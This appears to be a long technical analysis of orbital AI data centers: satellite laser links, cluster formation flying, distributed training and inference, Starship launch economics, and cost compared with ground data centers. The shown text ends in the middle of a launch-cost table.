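Laser beams spread with distance, just as microwave power beams do. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues calculate that a beam from a 10 cm telescope is at least 95 m in radius after 5,000 km, so a 10 cm telescope at the other end receives at most 1.6 microwatts of the 5 watts sent. Received power falls with the square of the distance. At half the distance, the beam covers a quarter of the area, so the receiver catches four times as much power.

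Each bit needs a minimum amount of light, so a weak signal can carry only a slow stream of data. Starlink's lasers reach about 100 Gbps over up to 5,400 km. Starcloud's next satellites will each have two smaller Starlink terminals that carry 25 Gbps over up to 4,000 km, with higher speeds over shorter distances, according to Converge Digest's *Starcloud taps SpaceX Starlink laser links for orbital data centers*. *Revolutionizing Wireless Communications with Space Data Centers* (2026) puts the best current links at 400 Gbps.

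Google wants about 10 Tbps per link, a hundred times Starlink's speed. It would use equipment made for data centers on the ground, which sends each data stream on a slightly different wavelength of infrared light. Twenty-four streams of 400 Gbps give 9.6 Tbps. Together they need about 240 microwatts at the receiver, 150 times the power received over a 5,000 km link. Google's researchers calculate that satellites with 10 cm telescopes could receive that much at distances up to about 300 km.

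At much shorter distances, a pair of satellites can run several beams side by side. The same 10 cm opening could hold four small telescopes at 1.25 km, or sixteen at 320 m, each with its own set of 24 streams. Pointing must be accurate to about a millionth of a radian, or 5 mm at 5 km. Commercial laser terminals already achieve this accuracy over thousands of kilometers.

Google's evidence so far is a laboratory test that sent 800 Gbps each way, or 1.6 Tbps in total, across a short gap. That is as much as two of the 24 planned streams would carry. The test shows that ordinary components can send data through open air at high speed, but they did not have to track a moving satellite or survive a launch. Google's two prototypes with Planet should provide the first test in orbit.

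### Flying 81 satellites within a kilometer

In Google's example cluster, all 81 satellites have almost the same orbit and take exactly the same time to complete it. Some orbits are very slightly more oval than others, so each satellite moves ahead of and behind the cluster's center, and above and below it, once per orbit. The cluster changes shape in a regular cycle but stays inside an ellipse twice as long as it is high, with neighbors roughly 100 to 200 m apart. If the Earth were a perfect sphere and nothing else disturbed the satellites, they could keep this formation without using fuel.

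The Earth's bulge at the equator slowly distorts the pattern. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues found that slightly changing the ellipse's proportions reduces the correction needed to less than 3 m/s a year for each kilometer from the center. A satellite at the edge of the cluster would need under 15 m/s over five years, a small amount for electric thrusters. The calculation is simplified, and differences in air drag between satellites would add to the total.

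All 81 satellites lie in one flat sheet, which roughly faces the Sun in a dawn-dusk orbit, so they don't shade one another. The number of satellites that fit grows with the square of the cluster's radius. At the same spacing, 8,000 satellites would need a cluster about 10 km in radius, and those at the edge would need ten times the correction.

The spacing may be a problem for large satellites. SpaceX's AI1 is 70 to 75 m wide, so two with their centers 100 m apart could have less than 30 m between their solar arrays. Satellites that large would have to fly farther apart, partly to keep the risk of collision acceptable, but their links could still reach 10 Tbps at 300 m or even a few kilometers.

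### Eight thousand racks against eight thousand satellites

Van Berkel compares a ground data center of 8,000 racks with a constellation of 8,000 satellites, each carrying about one rack of chips. The key measure is bisection bandwidth, the amount of data per second that a network can carry between its two halves.

On the ground, each rack has 72 links of 100 gigabytes per second into layers of switches, which give it many paths to every other rack. Half the racks can send data to the other half at

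½ × 8,000 × 72 × 100 GB/s = 28,800 TB/s.

In orbit, each satellite has lasers only to its nearest neighbors. Van Berkel considers a flat grid of 89 × 90 satellites with four links each, and a cube of 20 × 20 × 20 with six each. Links also join the opposite edges, so a cut through the middle of the network crosses two sets of links. At Starlink's 100 Gbps, or 12.5 GB/s, the totals are

grid: 2 × 90 × 12.5 GB/s = 2.25 TB/s
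cube: 2 × 20² × 12.5 GB/s = 10 TB/s.

The ground network therefore carries 2,880 times as much as the cube and 12,800 times as much as the grid.

A model with a trillion parameters illustrates the effect on training. Each rack holds a full copy, processes its own share of a batch of text, and calculates how each parameter should change. All the racks then average their results before the next step. Van Berkel assumes a batch of a million tokens, six operations per parameter per token, and 12 bytes per parameter crossing the middle of the network, so each step takes 6 × 10¹⁸ operations and moves 12 terabytes.

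The ground data center can do the calculations in about 3 ms, at half its peak speed, and move the data in 0.4 ms. The satellites can calculate just as fast, but the data take 1.2 seconds to cross the cube and 5.3 seconds to cross the grid, so training would run about 400 times slower in the cube and 1,800 times slower in the grid. It could be even slower, because the usual averaging methods send data across the middle of such a network more than once.

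Links of 10 Tbps are a hundred times faster and reduce the transfer time to 12 ms with the cube and 53 ms with the grid. Orbit would still be 4 times slower with the cube and 18 times slower with the grid. Van Berkel concludes that training the largest models cost-effectively in orbit is not credible within two to three years, and that even ten years looks optimistic.

### Larger batches change the answer

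The million-token batch accounts for much of that result. Split across 8,000 racks, it gives each rack only 125 tokens per step, and no one would use half a million chips that way. Meta's largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, used batches of up to 16 million tokens. A larger batch adds calculation to each step but not data to average, so the satellites spend a smaller share of their time waiting.

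The table repeats van Berkel's calculation for larger batches. It shows how many times slower training would be in orbit than on the ground, assuming the satellites can compute and send data at the same time.

| Tokens per batch | Grid, 100 Gbps | Cube, 100 Gbps | Grid, 10 Tbps | Cube, 10 Tbps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1,800 | 400 | 18 | 4 |
| 16 million | 110 | 25 | 1.1 | No slower |
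| 64 million | 28 | 6 | No slower | No slower |

With Starlink's present links, training in orbit is impractical in every row. With Google's planned links and realistic batch sizes, bandwidth is nearly no longer the limit. Batches can't keep growing, because beyond some size extra tokens per step improve the model very little. But a batch of 16 million tokens is within the range companies already use.

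The 100 Gbps columns also oddly pair satellites a few hundred meters apart with links designed for thousands of kilometers. A company that could fly satellites so close together would surely install faster lasers. Delay within the network also matters less than van Berkel suggests. A 16-million-token step takes about 48 ms to compute, while the delay is 0.6 ms across the cube and 1.8 ms across the grid, compared with 0.004 ms on the ground.

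The same model suggests that a single Google-style cluster would have enough bandwidth for large-scale training. Suppose 81 satellites in a 9 × 9 grid each carry one rack of the kind van Berkel describes. With 10 Tbps links and no connections between opposite edges, the cluster could move 11 TB/s across its middle. Training the trillion-parameter model with 16-million-token batches would need 2.5 TB/s, and the cluster could process 15 trillion tokens in a little over seven weeks.

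So Google's design could in principle handle a large training run, but at about 10 MW the cluster would be small by current standards. Van Berkel estimates that the largest runs draw tens of megawatts and that this figure grows 2.2-fold each year. Van Berkel also lists obstacles besides bandwidth. Operators would have to steer hundreds of laser beams for weeks, or tens of thousands in the 8,000-satellite versions, and reroute data whenever a satellite failed.

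### Training that synchronizes rarely

Another way to reduce the traffic is to average less often. DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, divides the chips into groups called learners. Each learner trains its own copy of the model on different text for many steps before it shares anything. The system then compares every learner's copy with the last shared version and updates that version:

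new version = old version − s × average of (old version − learner's copy).

With s equal to 1, this just averages the copies. In practice DiLoCo adds momentum, which carries part of the previous update into the next one and gives much better models. If the learners share their results every 100 steps instead of every step, total traffic falls a hundredfold.

Google's latest version, described in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, 2026), also removes most of the waiting. Decoupled DiLoCo divides the model into 24 pieces and sends one at each step while the learners keep training. A central program merges the pieces that arrive in time and leaves out any learner that is late or broken. That learner gets the current version when it returns.

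The resulting models were about as good as those trained in the ordinary way. A model with 5 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, averaged 69.8% on a set of text tests, against 70.1% for ordinary training. Results were similar for models of up to 9 billion parameters. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes a larger trial, in which Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions with only 2 to 5 Gbps between them. Training was more than 20 times faster than it would have been with conventional methods over those connections. In a simulation of eight data centers, the method needed 0.84 Gbps, compared with 198 Gbps for ordinary training.

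Decoupled training's tolerance of faults may be as useful in orbit as its low traffic. Douillard, Rush and colleagues simulated 1.2 million chips that each failed once a year, or about one failure every half minute. Eight decoupled learners still spent 88% of their time on useful work, compared with 58% for ordinary training that could drop the broken parts and continue. At the error rates in Google's proton-beam test, 10,000 chips in orbit would together have about four stoppages an hour, as many as 35,000 of the simulated chips. Decoupled training should cope with that easily, although it would not catch silent errors.

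However, these results don't show that the spread-out constellation could train a leading model, because Google tested its method with at most 16 learners, each a large group of tightly linked chips. If each AI1 satellite were a learner, 16 of them would supply 2 MW, far too little for such a model. Sixteen clusters of 81 satellites would supply about 155 MW. The method is therefore a way to link clusters after they have been built.

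The links between such clusters look feasible. If each cluster trained a trillion-parameter model on 4 to 16 million tokens per step, and exchanged all its parameters at two bytes each every 24 steps, it would need about 140 to 560 Gbps in each direction, which two to six Starlink-type lasers could carry over long distances. With very fast links inside each cluster and ordinary links between clusters, large training runs in orbit no longer look physically unreasonable.

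The evidence for models that large is thin. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) found that DiLoCo's results improve predictably as models grow, and Google's newer tests showed the same. But a 107-billion-parameter model trained with a related method, DiLoCoX, had a loss (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) of 4.20, against 3.90 with ordinary training. Import AI (2025), a newsletter on AI research, notes that the developers didn't disclose how much text they used and that the model was probably undertrained, so the gap might be different after a full run.

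More developers have since tried large runs. 0G, the company behind DiLoCoX, lists Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model from March 2026 whose contributors compressed their updates 146-fold. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) replaces exact averaging with approximate mixing of the learners' parameters, which reduces waiting and makes training more robust when connections fail. Its results range from comparable to DiLoCo's to nearly identical. This method could suit satellites with intermittent links.

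The most capable models still come from tightly connected data centers. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* found that the largest models trained over the internet used about a thousandth as much computing as leading models such as Grok 4. According to Import AI (2026), Epoch expects such runs to grow a great deal but probably not to catch up. Runs by volunteers are a poor guide to what SpaceX or Google could do with thousands of identical satellites, but they show that decentralized training is far from replacing ordinary training.

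Low-communication training also helps data centers on the ground. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* argues that companies could train one model across several smaller data centers built near power plants with a few hundred megawatts to spare. Fiber between those sites is faster and cheaper than lasers between satellites. Any method that makes training work in orbit would probably make it easier to find enough power on the ground first.

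### Inference on one satellite

Inference avoids most of these problems if the model fits on one satellite, because the satellites then don't need to exchange data. The fast connections between chips are all inside one cabinet, as they are on the ground, and van Berkel finds the same performance limits in both places.

One AI1 could serve a very large model if SpaceX's version of Nvidia's Vera Rubin cabinet keeps most of the ground version's memory. The ground version has about 20 terabytes of fast memory, and a trillion-parameter model takes up one or two terabytes. The rest can hold the key-value caches of users' conversations. In the benchmark that Troch and colleagues use, a 32,000-token prompt needs a 12.6-gigabyte cache, so more than a thousand of these caches would fit at once.

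### When a model needs several satellites

To run a bigger model or use the chips more efficiently, an operator may need several satellites to work on the same request. How far apart the satellites can be depends on how the operator divides the work.

The simplest way to split a model across satellites is to put its early layers on one and its later layers on others. Every token then has to pass through all of them in turn. With four satellites 100 km apart in a loop, travel adds about 1.3 ms per token, which is tolerable if the model takes 10 ms to produce one. At 1,000 km, it adds 13 ms and more than halves the speed. *Communication-Efficient Collaborative LLM Inference over LEO Satellite Networks* (2026) shows that once such a chain is full of requests, its slowest satellite limits its throughput. *Satellite Intelligence* (2026) points out that the whole chain also stops if one satellite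 loses power. In a dawn-dusk orbit, that would happen mainly in the eclipse season.

Data centers on the ground often use one group of chips to read prompts and another to write answers, since the two jobs strain the hardware in different ways. The first group builds a cache from each prompt and sends it to the second once. Distance adds little delay, only 3.3 ms per 1,000 km, but the caches are large. Troch and colleagues calculate that the transfer would take up 24 to 31% of the wait for the first token at 100 Gbps, and 4 to 6% at 800 Gbps. Starcloud's 25 Gbps terminals would need about four seconds to send the cache for a 32,000-token prompt, which would more than double the wait. Sending parts of the cache while the model is still reading the prompt would hide some of the delay.

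Distance matters most if the operator splits individual layers across satellites. Many large models contain groups of parameters called experts and use only a few of them for each token. Putting the experts on one satellite and the rest of the model on another requires a round trip at every layer, for every token. Qwen3-235B has 94 such layers, so at 100 km the trips alone take 63 ms per token and limit each user to 16 tokens a second. Troch and colleagues find that, for three large open models, the satellites must be within about 1 to 3 km of each other to keep this delay to 10% of a 10 ms token time, even with 800 Gbps links. A Google-style cluster could meet that limit, but SpaceX's constellation could not.

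### Reinforcement learning

Training also includes a stage much like inference, called reinforcement learning. A model attempts many tasks, a program scores the attempts, and a trainer adjusts the model to make the successful ones more likely. The attempts, called rollouts, are independent of one another, so a company could produce them in orbit and keep the trainer in a data center on the ground. A silent error in orbit would usually spoil only one rollout.

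The main difficulty is keeping the satellites' copies of the model up to date, because the trainer changes the model after every step. A trillion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter is two terabytes, which takes nearly half an hour to send over a 10 Gbps link.

Most of that data doesn't need to be sent. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) found that about 99% of the changes in each step disappear when the computer rounds the parameters to the 16-bit format the model runs on. The trainer can send just the remaining 1%, and the other computers can rebuild exactly the same model, which cuts the traffic more than a hundredfold. *SparseRL-Sync* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar saving, also with no loss of accuracy. An update of around 20 gigabytes would take 16 seconds at 10 Gbps.

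*AuroraRL* (2026) uses this idea on the ground, connecting a central trainer to rollouts in several regions over links of up to 10 Gbps. One relay in each region receives the update and forwards it to the other machines there, and a satellite could do the same for its neighbors. The saving depends on updates being small, as is typical in reinforcement learning, so it would not apply to the early stages of training. Rollouts that use many tools would also need ordinary processors on the satellite or repeated trips to the ground. Even so, rollouts are the part of training best suited to the satellites SpaceX and Starcloud plan to launch first.

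### Which work fits

The table compares workloads on a constellation with satellites hundreds of kilometers apart and links of 25 to 100 Gbps, and on a tight cluster with Google's planned 10 Tbps links. Nobody has flown such a cluster, so every entry in the last column depends on it working.

| Workload | Data that must move | Spread-out constellation | Tight cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat and other text inference | Kilobytes per request | Good fit | Good fit |
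| Large batches of text with no user waiting | Kilobytes per request | Best fit | Good fit |
| Reinforcement learning rollouts | About 20 GB per model update | Good fit | Good fit |
| Agents with tools on the ground | A round trip per tool call | Good fit for long tasks | Good fit for long tasks |
| Video for many viewers | Megabits per second per viewer | Limited by ground links | Limited by ground links |
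| Fast control of robots | Constant round trips | Poor fit | Poor fit |
| Inference with separate satellites for prompts and answers | Gigabytes per request | Possible, but slower to start | Good fit |
| Inference with experts on a separate satellite | A round trip per layer for every token | Impractical | Possible within 1 to 3 km |
| Training a small model on one satellite | Training text only | Good fit | Good fit |
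| Training a trillion-parameter model | Terabytes per step | Impractical | Possible in theory |
| Training the largest models across many clusters | Terabytes every few dozen steps | Impractical | Unproven at this scale |

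## Launch cost and how far it could fall

In the 20 kg/kW case, a gigawatt of satellites weighs 20,000 tonnes, so every $100/kg in launch cost adds $2 billion to the total. Forethought puts the current launch cost at about $1,500/kg. At that rate, launching a gigawatt would cost $30 billion, more than the $25.6 billion cost of the computers on board.

### Cost, price and today's figures

Launch cost is what a flight costs the rocket's operator, and launch price is what a customer pays. SpaceX launches its own satellites at cost, while Starcloud and Google have to pay the launch price. Nearly all published figures are prices. New Space Economy, a site that covers the space business, notes that SpaceX's prospectus gives neither an internal cost for a Falcon 9 launch nor a verified cost per kilogram for Starship.

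SpaceX's June prospectus cites NASA figures for launch costs of $18,500/kg for the historical average, $2,700/kg for the first Falcon 9 in 2010 and $1,400/kg for the first Falcon Heavy in 2018. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues use $1,800/kg for Falcon Heavy, probably because they adjust for inflation, and $3,600/kg for the Falcon 9 with a reusable booster. According to The Next Web's *SpaceX has spent more than $15 billion on Starship* (2026), Falcon 9 customers pay about $2,700 to $3,000 per kg.

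Forethought's $1,500 per kilogram is close to the Falcon Heavy price, which few customers have paid. By the end of March 2026, Falcon Heavy had flown 11 times, compared with about 620 times for Falcon 9. These prices are also for a full rocket. A customer who buys a whole flight but fills half of it pays twice as much per kilogram.

In its prospectus, SpaceX aims to cut the cost of reaching orbit by at least 99% from the historical average, which means $185/kg or less. The Next Web reports a target for Starship of $10 to $100/kg, based on a $90 million vehicle that flies 100 times.

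### Google's learning curve

In many industries, the price falls by a steady percentage each time total production doubles. Solar panels have become about 20% cheaper per doubling for more than 40 years. Google's researchers found a similar rate in SpaceX's prices, which fell from at least $30,000/kg for its first rocket, Falcon 1, to $1,800 for Falcon Heavy. If the trend continues,

price = starting price × 0.8ᵈ,

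where d is the number of times the total mass launched has doubled. Going from $1,500 to $200 is a 7.5-fold reduction, which takes

d = ln 7.5 ÷ ln 1.25 = 9.0 doublings.

Google starts from a launch price of $1,800 per kilogram and estimates that the price would fall below $200 around 2035 if the total mass SpaceX has launched doubled 9.8 times. SpaceX had launched 400 tonnes when it introduced Falcon Heavy, so it would need to launch about 370,000 tonnes more. That is roughly 1,800 Starship flights of 200 tonnes each, or 180 a year for ten years. If SpaceX launched only 104,000 tonnes, the price would fall to $300 per kilogram.

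Nine doublings multiply the starting mass by more than 500, so the result depends heavily on where the curve starts. By March 31, 2026, SpaceX had launched about 7,400 tonnes, more than 18 times Google's starting mass. On Google's curve, the price should already have fallen to about $700/kg, but it is still at least twice that.

The table shows how much more SpaceX would have to launch to reach $200 from three starting points. The last column assumes Google's 180 flights a year, each carrying 200 tonnes.

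| Starting point | Starting price | Mass already launched | Further mass needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon Heavy's introduction (Google) | $1,800/kg | 400 t | 370,000 t | 10 years |
| SpaceX's total in March 2026 | $1,500/kg | 7,400 t | 3.9 million t | 107 years |
| Starship counted separately | $1,000/kg | 1,000 t | 147,000 t | 4 years |

The starting values in the last row are only an illustration, but Google's reasoning supports restarting the learning curve, since it treats the arrival of a new rocket as a turning point for prices. The tonnage required also depends on the learning rate, which Google found to be 18 to 24%, depending on the data it used. From Google's starting point, a rate of 18% would require about 860,000 tonnes, and 24% would require about 100,000.

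The calculation can give either four years or a century, so it is weak evidence for the 2035 date. SpaceX's big price cuts came when it introduced new rockets, and its prices have not fallen since 2018 despite hundreds of flights. Its costs may well have fallen since then, but if so, it kept the savings. The curve does show that a sevenfold drop would not be unusual given SpaceX's record.

Demand is also a problem. SpaceX launched 2,213 tonnes in 2025, according to Charting the Rubicon's *spacex s1 chart pack*, and Google's path requires an average of 37,000 tonnes a year. Google's researchers think that growth is unlikely without large new constellations from other companies, and suggest that orbital computing could be one. But those companies won't buy the launches until the price has fallen. SpaceX could get past this problem by launching its own Starlink satellites. It wants 100,000 V3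 satellites, which at about 2 tonnes each would total about 200,000 tonnes, more than half of what Google's path needs.

### What reuse does to the cost of a flight

Another way to forecast the cost is to add up what a flight consumes. Starship has two stages, a booster called Super Heavy and an upper stage called Ship, which carries the cargo to orbit. The cost per kilogram is

(booster cost ÷ booster flights + ship cost ÷ ship flights + operations) ÷ payload.

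Forethought's figures imply $60 million for a booster and $30 million for a ship. Operations, which include propellant and refurbishment, cost $5 million per flight at first and less as SpaceX gains experience. The payload is 200 tonnes if SpaceX discards both stages, 180 if it recovers the booster and 150 if it recovers both, since a returning stage needs fuel and equipment for landing. With ten flights per stage, a launch costs

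$6 million + $3 million + $5 million = $14 million,

or $93/kg for 150 tonnes.

Since the current Starship's design payload is only 100 tonnes, the last column of the table cuts all of Forethought's payloads by a third.

| Flights per booster | Flights per ship | Cost per flight | Forethought's payload | Payload cut by a third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $95 million | $475/kg | $713/kg |
| 10 | 1 | $41 million | $228/kg | $342/kg |
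| 10 | 10 | $14 million | $93/kg | $140/kg |
| 25 | 25 | $7.6 million | $51/kg | $76/kg |
| 50 | 50 | $4.8 million | $32/kg | $48/kg |
| 100 | 100 | $2.9 million | $19/kg | $29/kg |

Most of the savings come from the first few reflights. If boosters last ten flights and the payload is 150 tonnes, launch costs $173/kg when each ship flies twice and $113/kg when it flies five times. SpaceX could therefore get close to $100/kg, the level at which Forethought expects orbital data centers to break even with those on the ground, without ships that last for decades.

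The number of flights per stage is an average, so it has to include stages lost in accidents. A stage that never wore out but had a 4% chance of being lost on each flight would average 25 flights. Averaging 100 flights would require a loss rate of 1%. Forethought calls 25 flights "like Falcon," but it also says a typical Falcon booster makes about 15 reflights, and the record in the prospectus is 34. At 15 flights per stage, Starship would cost $73/kg. Falcon 9 also doesn't show how long Starship's upper stage will last, because SpaceX discards Falcon 9's upper stage after each flight.

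Google's researchers did a similar calculation for a later Starship that carries 200 tonnes. They estimated a launch cost of about $460/kg without reuse, at most $60/kg if each component is used ten times, and about $15/kg if each is used 100 times. In their estimate, the cost can't fall below the roughly $8/kg spent on propellant. Forethought's minimum is $13/kg for a 150-tonne payload, because it includes $1.1 million for ground operations as well as $0.9 million for propellant.

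### Refurbishment could matter more than the number of flights

Based on Falcon 9, Google assumes that refurbishing Starship costs about 1% of the vehicle's price per flight. But a Falcon 9 booster never reaches orbital speed, while the underside of a ship returning from orbit heats up to more than 1,400°C. Musk has called a reusable heat shield the "biggest remaining problem" for Starship. The Space Shuttle never became cheap even though NASA reused its orbiters for 30 years, partly because each orbiter needed months of work between flights.

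Google also tested a refurbishment cost of 15% and got $38/kg for components that fly 100 times. That looks too low, because the vehicle accounts for about $450/kg of Google's estimate without reuse, and 15% of that is already $68/kg.

The next table changes one or two of Forethought's assumptions at a time. The refurbishment rows add $2 million per flight for propellant and ground operations.

| Assumption | 10 flights per stage | 25 flights per stage |
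|---|---|---|
| Forethought's figures | $93/kg | $51/kg |
| Vehicle costs $180 million instead of $90 million | $153/kg | $75/kg |
| Payload of 100 tonnes | $140/kg | $76/kg |
| Refurbishment at 15% of the vehicle's cost | $163/kg | $127/kg |
| 15% refurbishment and 100 tonnes | $245/kg | $191/kg |

If refurbishment stays at 15%, the cost with a 150-tonne payload can't fall below about $103/kg, however many times the stages fly. The time and labor SpaceX needs between flights of the same ship will therefore be a better guide to future costs than the total number of flights.

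In a note quoted in *Starship’s path to reusability looks murky after SpaceX’s S-1* (2026), analyst Tim Farrar estimates that a Starship flight without full reuse could cost as much as $100 million, or $1,000/kg for a 100-tonne payload. Forethought's figure for a Starship that reuses only its booster is much lower, at $228/kg. The estimates differ because Farrar's cost per flight is 2.4 times as high and the payload is a little more than half as large. Farrar also thinks Starship may not reach 100 tonnes.

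For the first years of routine reuse, $150 to $250/kg seems a reasonable range for SpaceX's own cost. It allows for a payload of around 100 tonnes and some expensive refurbishment. A cost of $50/kg would require a larger Starship, cheap refurbishment and reliability that no upper stage has yet demonstrated.

### Why customers may pay several times the cost

A company without close competitors can charge almost as much as its customers' next-best option would cost them. Google's researchers cite estimates that SpaceX's profit margin is as high as 75%, which would make the price four times the cost. At that margin, a Starship launch that cost $60/kg would sell for $240/kg, and the $140/kg cost for ten flights per stage and a 100-tonne payload would mean a price of $560/kg.

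SpaceX has also spent more than $15 billion on Starship, compared with about $400 million to develop Falcon 9, according to The Standard's *SpaceX spending on Starship tops 15 billion*. Spread over 100,000 tonnes of cargo, $15 billion is $150/kg, which none of the reuse calculations include. The money is already spent, so it shouldn't affect whether SpaceX launches one more of its own satellites, but investors will expect to earn it back.

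SpaceX can only charge so much, because a company that needs launches at $200/kg to make a profit won't buy them at $560. It might offer large discounts to fill flights that would otherwise not happen, but it has little reason to while flights are scarce. Only 312 of the 2,213 tonnes it launched in 2025 were for customers, and each Starship flight it sells is one it can't use for its own satellites.

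Starcloud and Google would also be competing with SpaceX's own computing service. SpaceX does launch competitors' satellites, and its December 2026 schedule includes broadband satellites for both OneWeb and Amazon. It is therefore less likely to refuse competitors outright, but it might not offer them a price near cost. If SpaceX's launch cost falls to $100/kg, its own satellites could be profitable while Starcloud's, launched on the same rocket at a higher price, are not.

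### Where Starship stands in December 2026

SpaceX introduced the current version of Starship in May 2026. It has flown four times since then, and a fifth flight is due in December.

| Flight | Date | Result or plan |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | May 2026 | First flight of the current version |
| 13 | July 24 | Suborbital flight; booster hit the water hard |
| 14 | September 28 | First orbit; 26 Starlink V3 satellites deployed |
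| 15 | November 13–14 | First catch of a ship; booster diverted to the sea |
| 16 | December 16 at the earliest | New booster and ship; 26 more satellites |

On Flight 13, Starship's booster splashed down on target but "hard," according to Spaceflight Now's *Super Heavy-Starship rocket chalks up mostly successful test flight* (2026). Flight 14 was the first to do useful work in orbit, Wall reported in *Wow! Watch SpaceX's Starship megarocket deploy satellites into orbit for 1st time* (2026).

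On Flight 15, SpaceX tried to catch both stages with the mechanical arms on its launch tower in Texas. The ship came back after 22.5 hours in space, and the arms caught it at the first attempt. The booster had a low-fuel alarm and diverted to a splashdown in the Gulf, according to Wall (2026), in *What's next for SpaceX's Starship after epic Flight 15 chopsticks catch?*

The catch was a major step, because a ship returns from a much greater height and at a much higher speed than a booster. It showed that a ship can survive the return and land precisely, but not that SpaceX can cheaply prepare it to fly again. No ship has flown twice, and Flight 16 won't change that, because both of its stages are new, according to Lausson (2026) in *Le vol 16 de la fusée géante Starship devait marquer un tournant*. The date and payload in the table come from 林 (2026), in *SpaceX年底發射排程滿檔 星艦第16次試飛預計12月中旬登場*.

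Booster reuse is less settled than it appears in the cost models. SpaceX has caught three boosters and reflown two, all of them earlier versions. It has not yet caught one of the current version, which has different engines and redesigned steering fins. Given its experience with Falcon 9, SpaceX will probably succeed, but until it does, even the $228 to $342/kg for a Starship with a reusable booster is a forecast.

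### Payload carried and payload assumed

Flight 14 carried roughly 52 tonnes, assuming about 2 tonnes per satellite. That is about half the current version's design payload, and a quarter to a third of the 150 to 200 tonnes in the forecasts. If SpaceX used each stage only once, a $95 million flight carrying 52 tonnes would cost about $1,800/kg, no cheaper than Falcon Heavy. Even with ten flights per stage, the cost would be $269/kg.

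Starship may be able to lift more than 52 tonnes, since SpaceX has good reasons to leave a margin while testing a new rocket. The company expects a single launch to carry up to 60 V3 satellites. At 2 tonnes each, they would weigh 120 tonnes, so that plan requires either lighter satellites or a later version of Starship. In its prospectus, SpaceX defines payload capacity as a theoretical figure from simulations and warns that the actual payload may differ.

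Orbital data centers also need a sun-synchronous orbit, which is harder to reach than the orbit these payload figures usually assume. A rocket launching eastward from Texas gains about 0.4 km/s from the Earth's rotation. A sun-synchronous orbit runs almost north to south and slightly westward, so the rocket loses that gain and can deliver less mass to orbit, with the whole reduction coming out of the cargo. A ship that weighs 250 tonnes on reaching an ordinary orbit, including 100 tonnes of cargo, could carry very roughly 25 tonnes less to a sun-synchronous one, which would raise the cost per kilogram by about a third. Forethought's and Google's launch estimates include no separate allowance for this.

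### New Glenn and Long March 9

SpaceX's nearest American competitor is Blue Origin, whose New Glenn rocket carries 45 tonnes to low Earth orbit. Blue Origin landed its first New Glenn booster in November 2025 and has announced a larger version that would carry more than 70 tonnes, which Forethought expected in 2027 at the earliest. But Blue Origin shelved its work on a reusable upper stage in 2025. If it discarded a $20 million upper stage on every flight, that stage alone would add $444/kg to the cost of launching a full 45-tonne payload, or $286/kg for 70 tonnes. New Glenn could therefore limit what SpaceX charges, but probably not to anywhere near $100/kg.

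China's Long March 9 would carry 150 tonnes, and Forethought expects it to first fly between 2030 and 2033. A rocket that size could make launches cheap for a Chinese constellation in the 2030s. American companies might benefit less, because US export rules have long kept American satellites off Chinese rockets. Forethought found no comparable program in Europe, Japan or India, and in May 2026 it judged Starship's closest competitors to be three to five years behind.

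### What would confirm each level

Each level of launch cost would require something that outsiders can observe. The table assumes a vehicle that costs about $90 million.

| SpaceX's cost | What has to happen | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| $700–1,000/kg | Starship delivers about 100 tonnes in one flight | About 52 tonnes delivered |
| $230–340/kg | Boosters of the current version average ten flights | None caught |
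| $140–250/kg | Ships also average ten flights, with payloads of 100 tonnes | One caught, none reflown |
| About $100/kg | The same, with 150 tonnes and refurbishment at about 3% of the vehicle's cost | Larger version still in design |
| About $50/kg | Both stages average 25 flights, with fewer than 4% of flights losing a stage | Too few flights to measure |
| Below $20/kg | Both stages average 100 flights, with a loss rate below 1% | Record for a Falcon 9 booster is 34 reflights |

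The most useful evidence on launch cost over the next year would come from flying the same ship a second and third time. If SpaceX can refly a ship within a few weeks without replacing much of its heat shield, a cost below $250/kg becomes likely. If each ship needs months of repairs between flights, reaching the forecast $100/kg or less will require a different design.

SpaceX could lower its launch costs without lowering its prices, so prices need separate evidence. The best evidence would be a contract in which an unrelated company buys many Starship flights at a published price. At $200/kg, the customer would pay $20 million for a flight carrying 100 tonnes.

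## Total cost compared with a data center on Earth

Even very cheap launch is no use if the satellites cost too much. One can compare orbit and Earth fairly by pricing a gigawatt of computing in each place for five years, roughly as long as the chips stay useful. The chips and servers cost the same in both, $25.6 billion per gigawatt in Forethought's model. On Earth, the operator also pays for power, cooling, buildings and staff. In orbit, it pays for solar arrays, radiators, the body of the satellite, launch, and enough spare capacity to cover failures that nobody can repair.

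### Forethought's six scenarios

Forethought modeled three data centers on the ground and three in orbit. The table gives their costs over five years, in billions of dollars per gigawatt.

| Scenario | Chips and servers | Everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth, grid power | 25.6 | 12.0 | 37.6 |
| Earth, on-site solar with gas backup | 25.6 | 11.2 | 36.8 |
| Earth, off-grid with batteries only | 25.6 | 16.9 | 42.5 |
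| Orbit, launch at $250/kg | 25.6 | 22.6 | 48.2 |
| Orbit, launch at $100/kg | 25.6 | 9.4 | 35.0 |
| Orbit, launch at $50/kg | 25.6 | 4.7 | 30.3 |

The totals depend heavily on how long each asset lasts. Forethought spreads the cost of buildings and power equipment on Earth over 20 years, so a five-year total includes only a quarter of that cost but the full cost of a satellite. This is fair if the building is still wanted in 15 years, which seems likely for a site with a good power supply.

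Launch cost explains most of the difference between the orbital scenarios. If the satellites weigh 40 kg/kW, cutting launch cost from $250/kg to $100/kg saves about $8 billion of the $13 billion difference, including launches of spare capacity. The last two scenarios also assume equipment 17% and 54% lighter than its equivalent on the ground. Lighter servers save less money when launch is cheap. Removing 54% of the mass of an ordinary cabinet saves about $9.5 billion per gigawatt at $1,500/kg, but only $0.3 billion at $50/kg.

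### Launch for the three mass cases

Launch alone, without spares, would cost the following amounts per gigawatt.

| Satellite mass | $1,500/kg | $250/kg | $100/kg |
|---|---|---|---|
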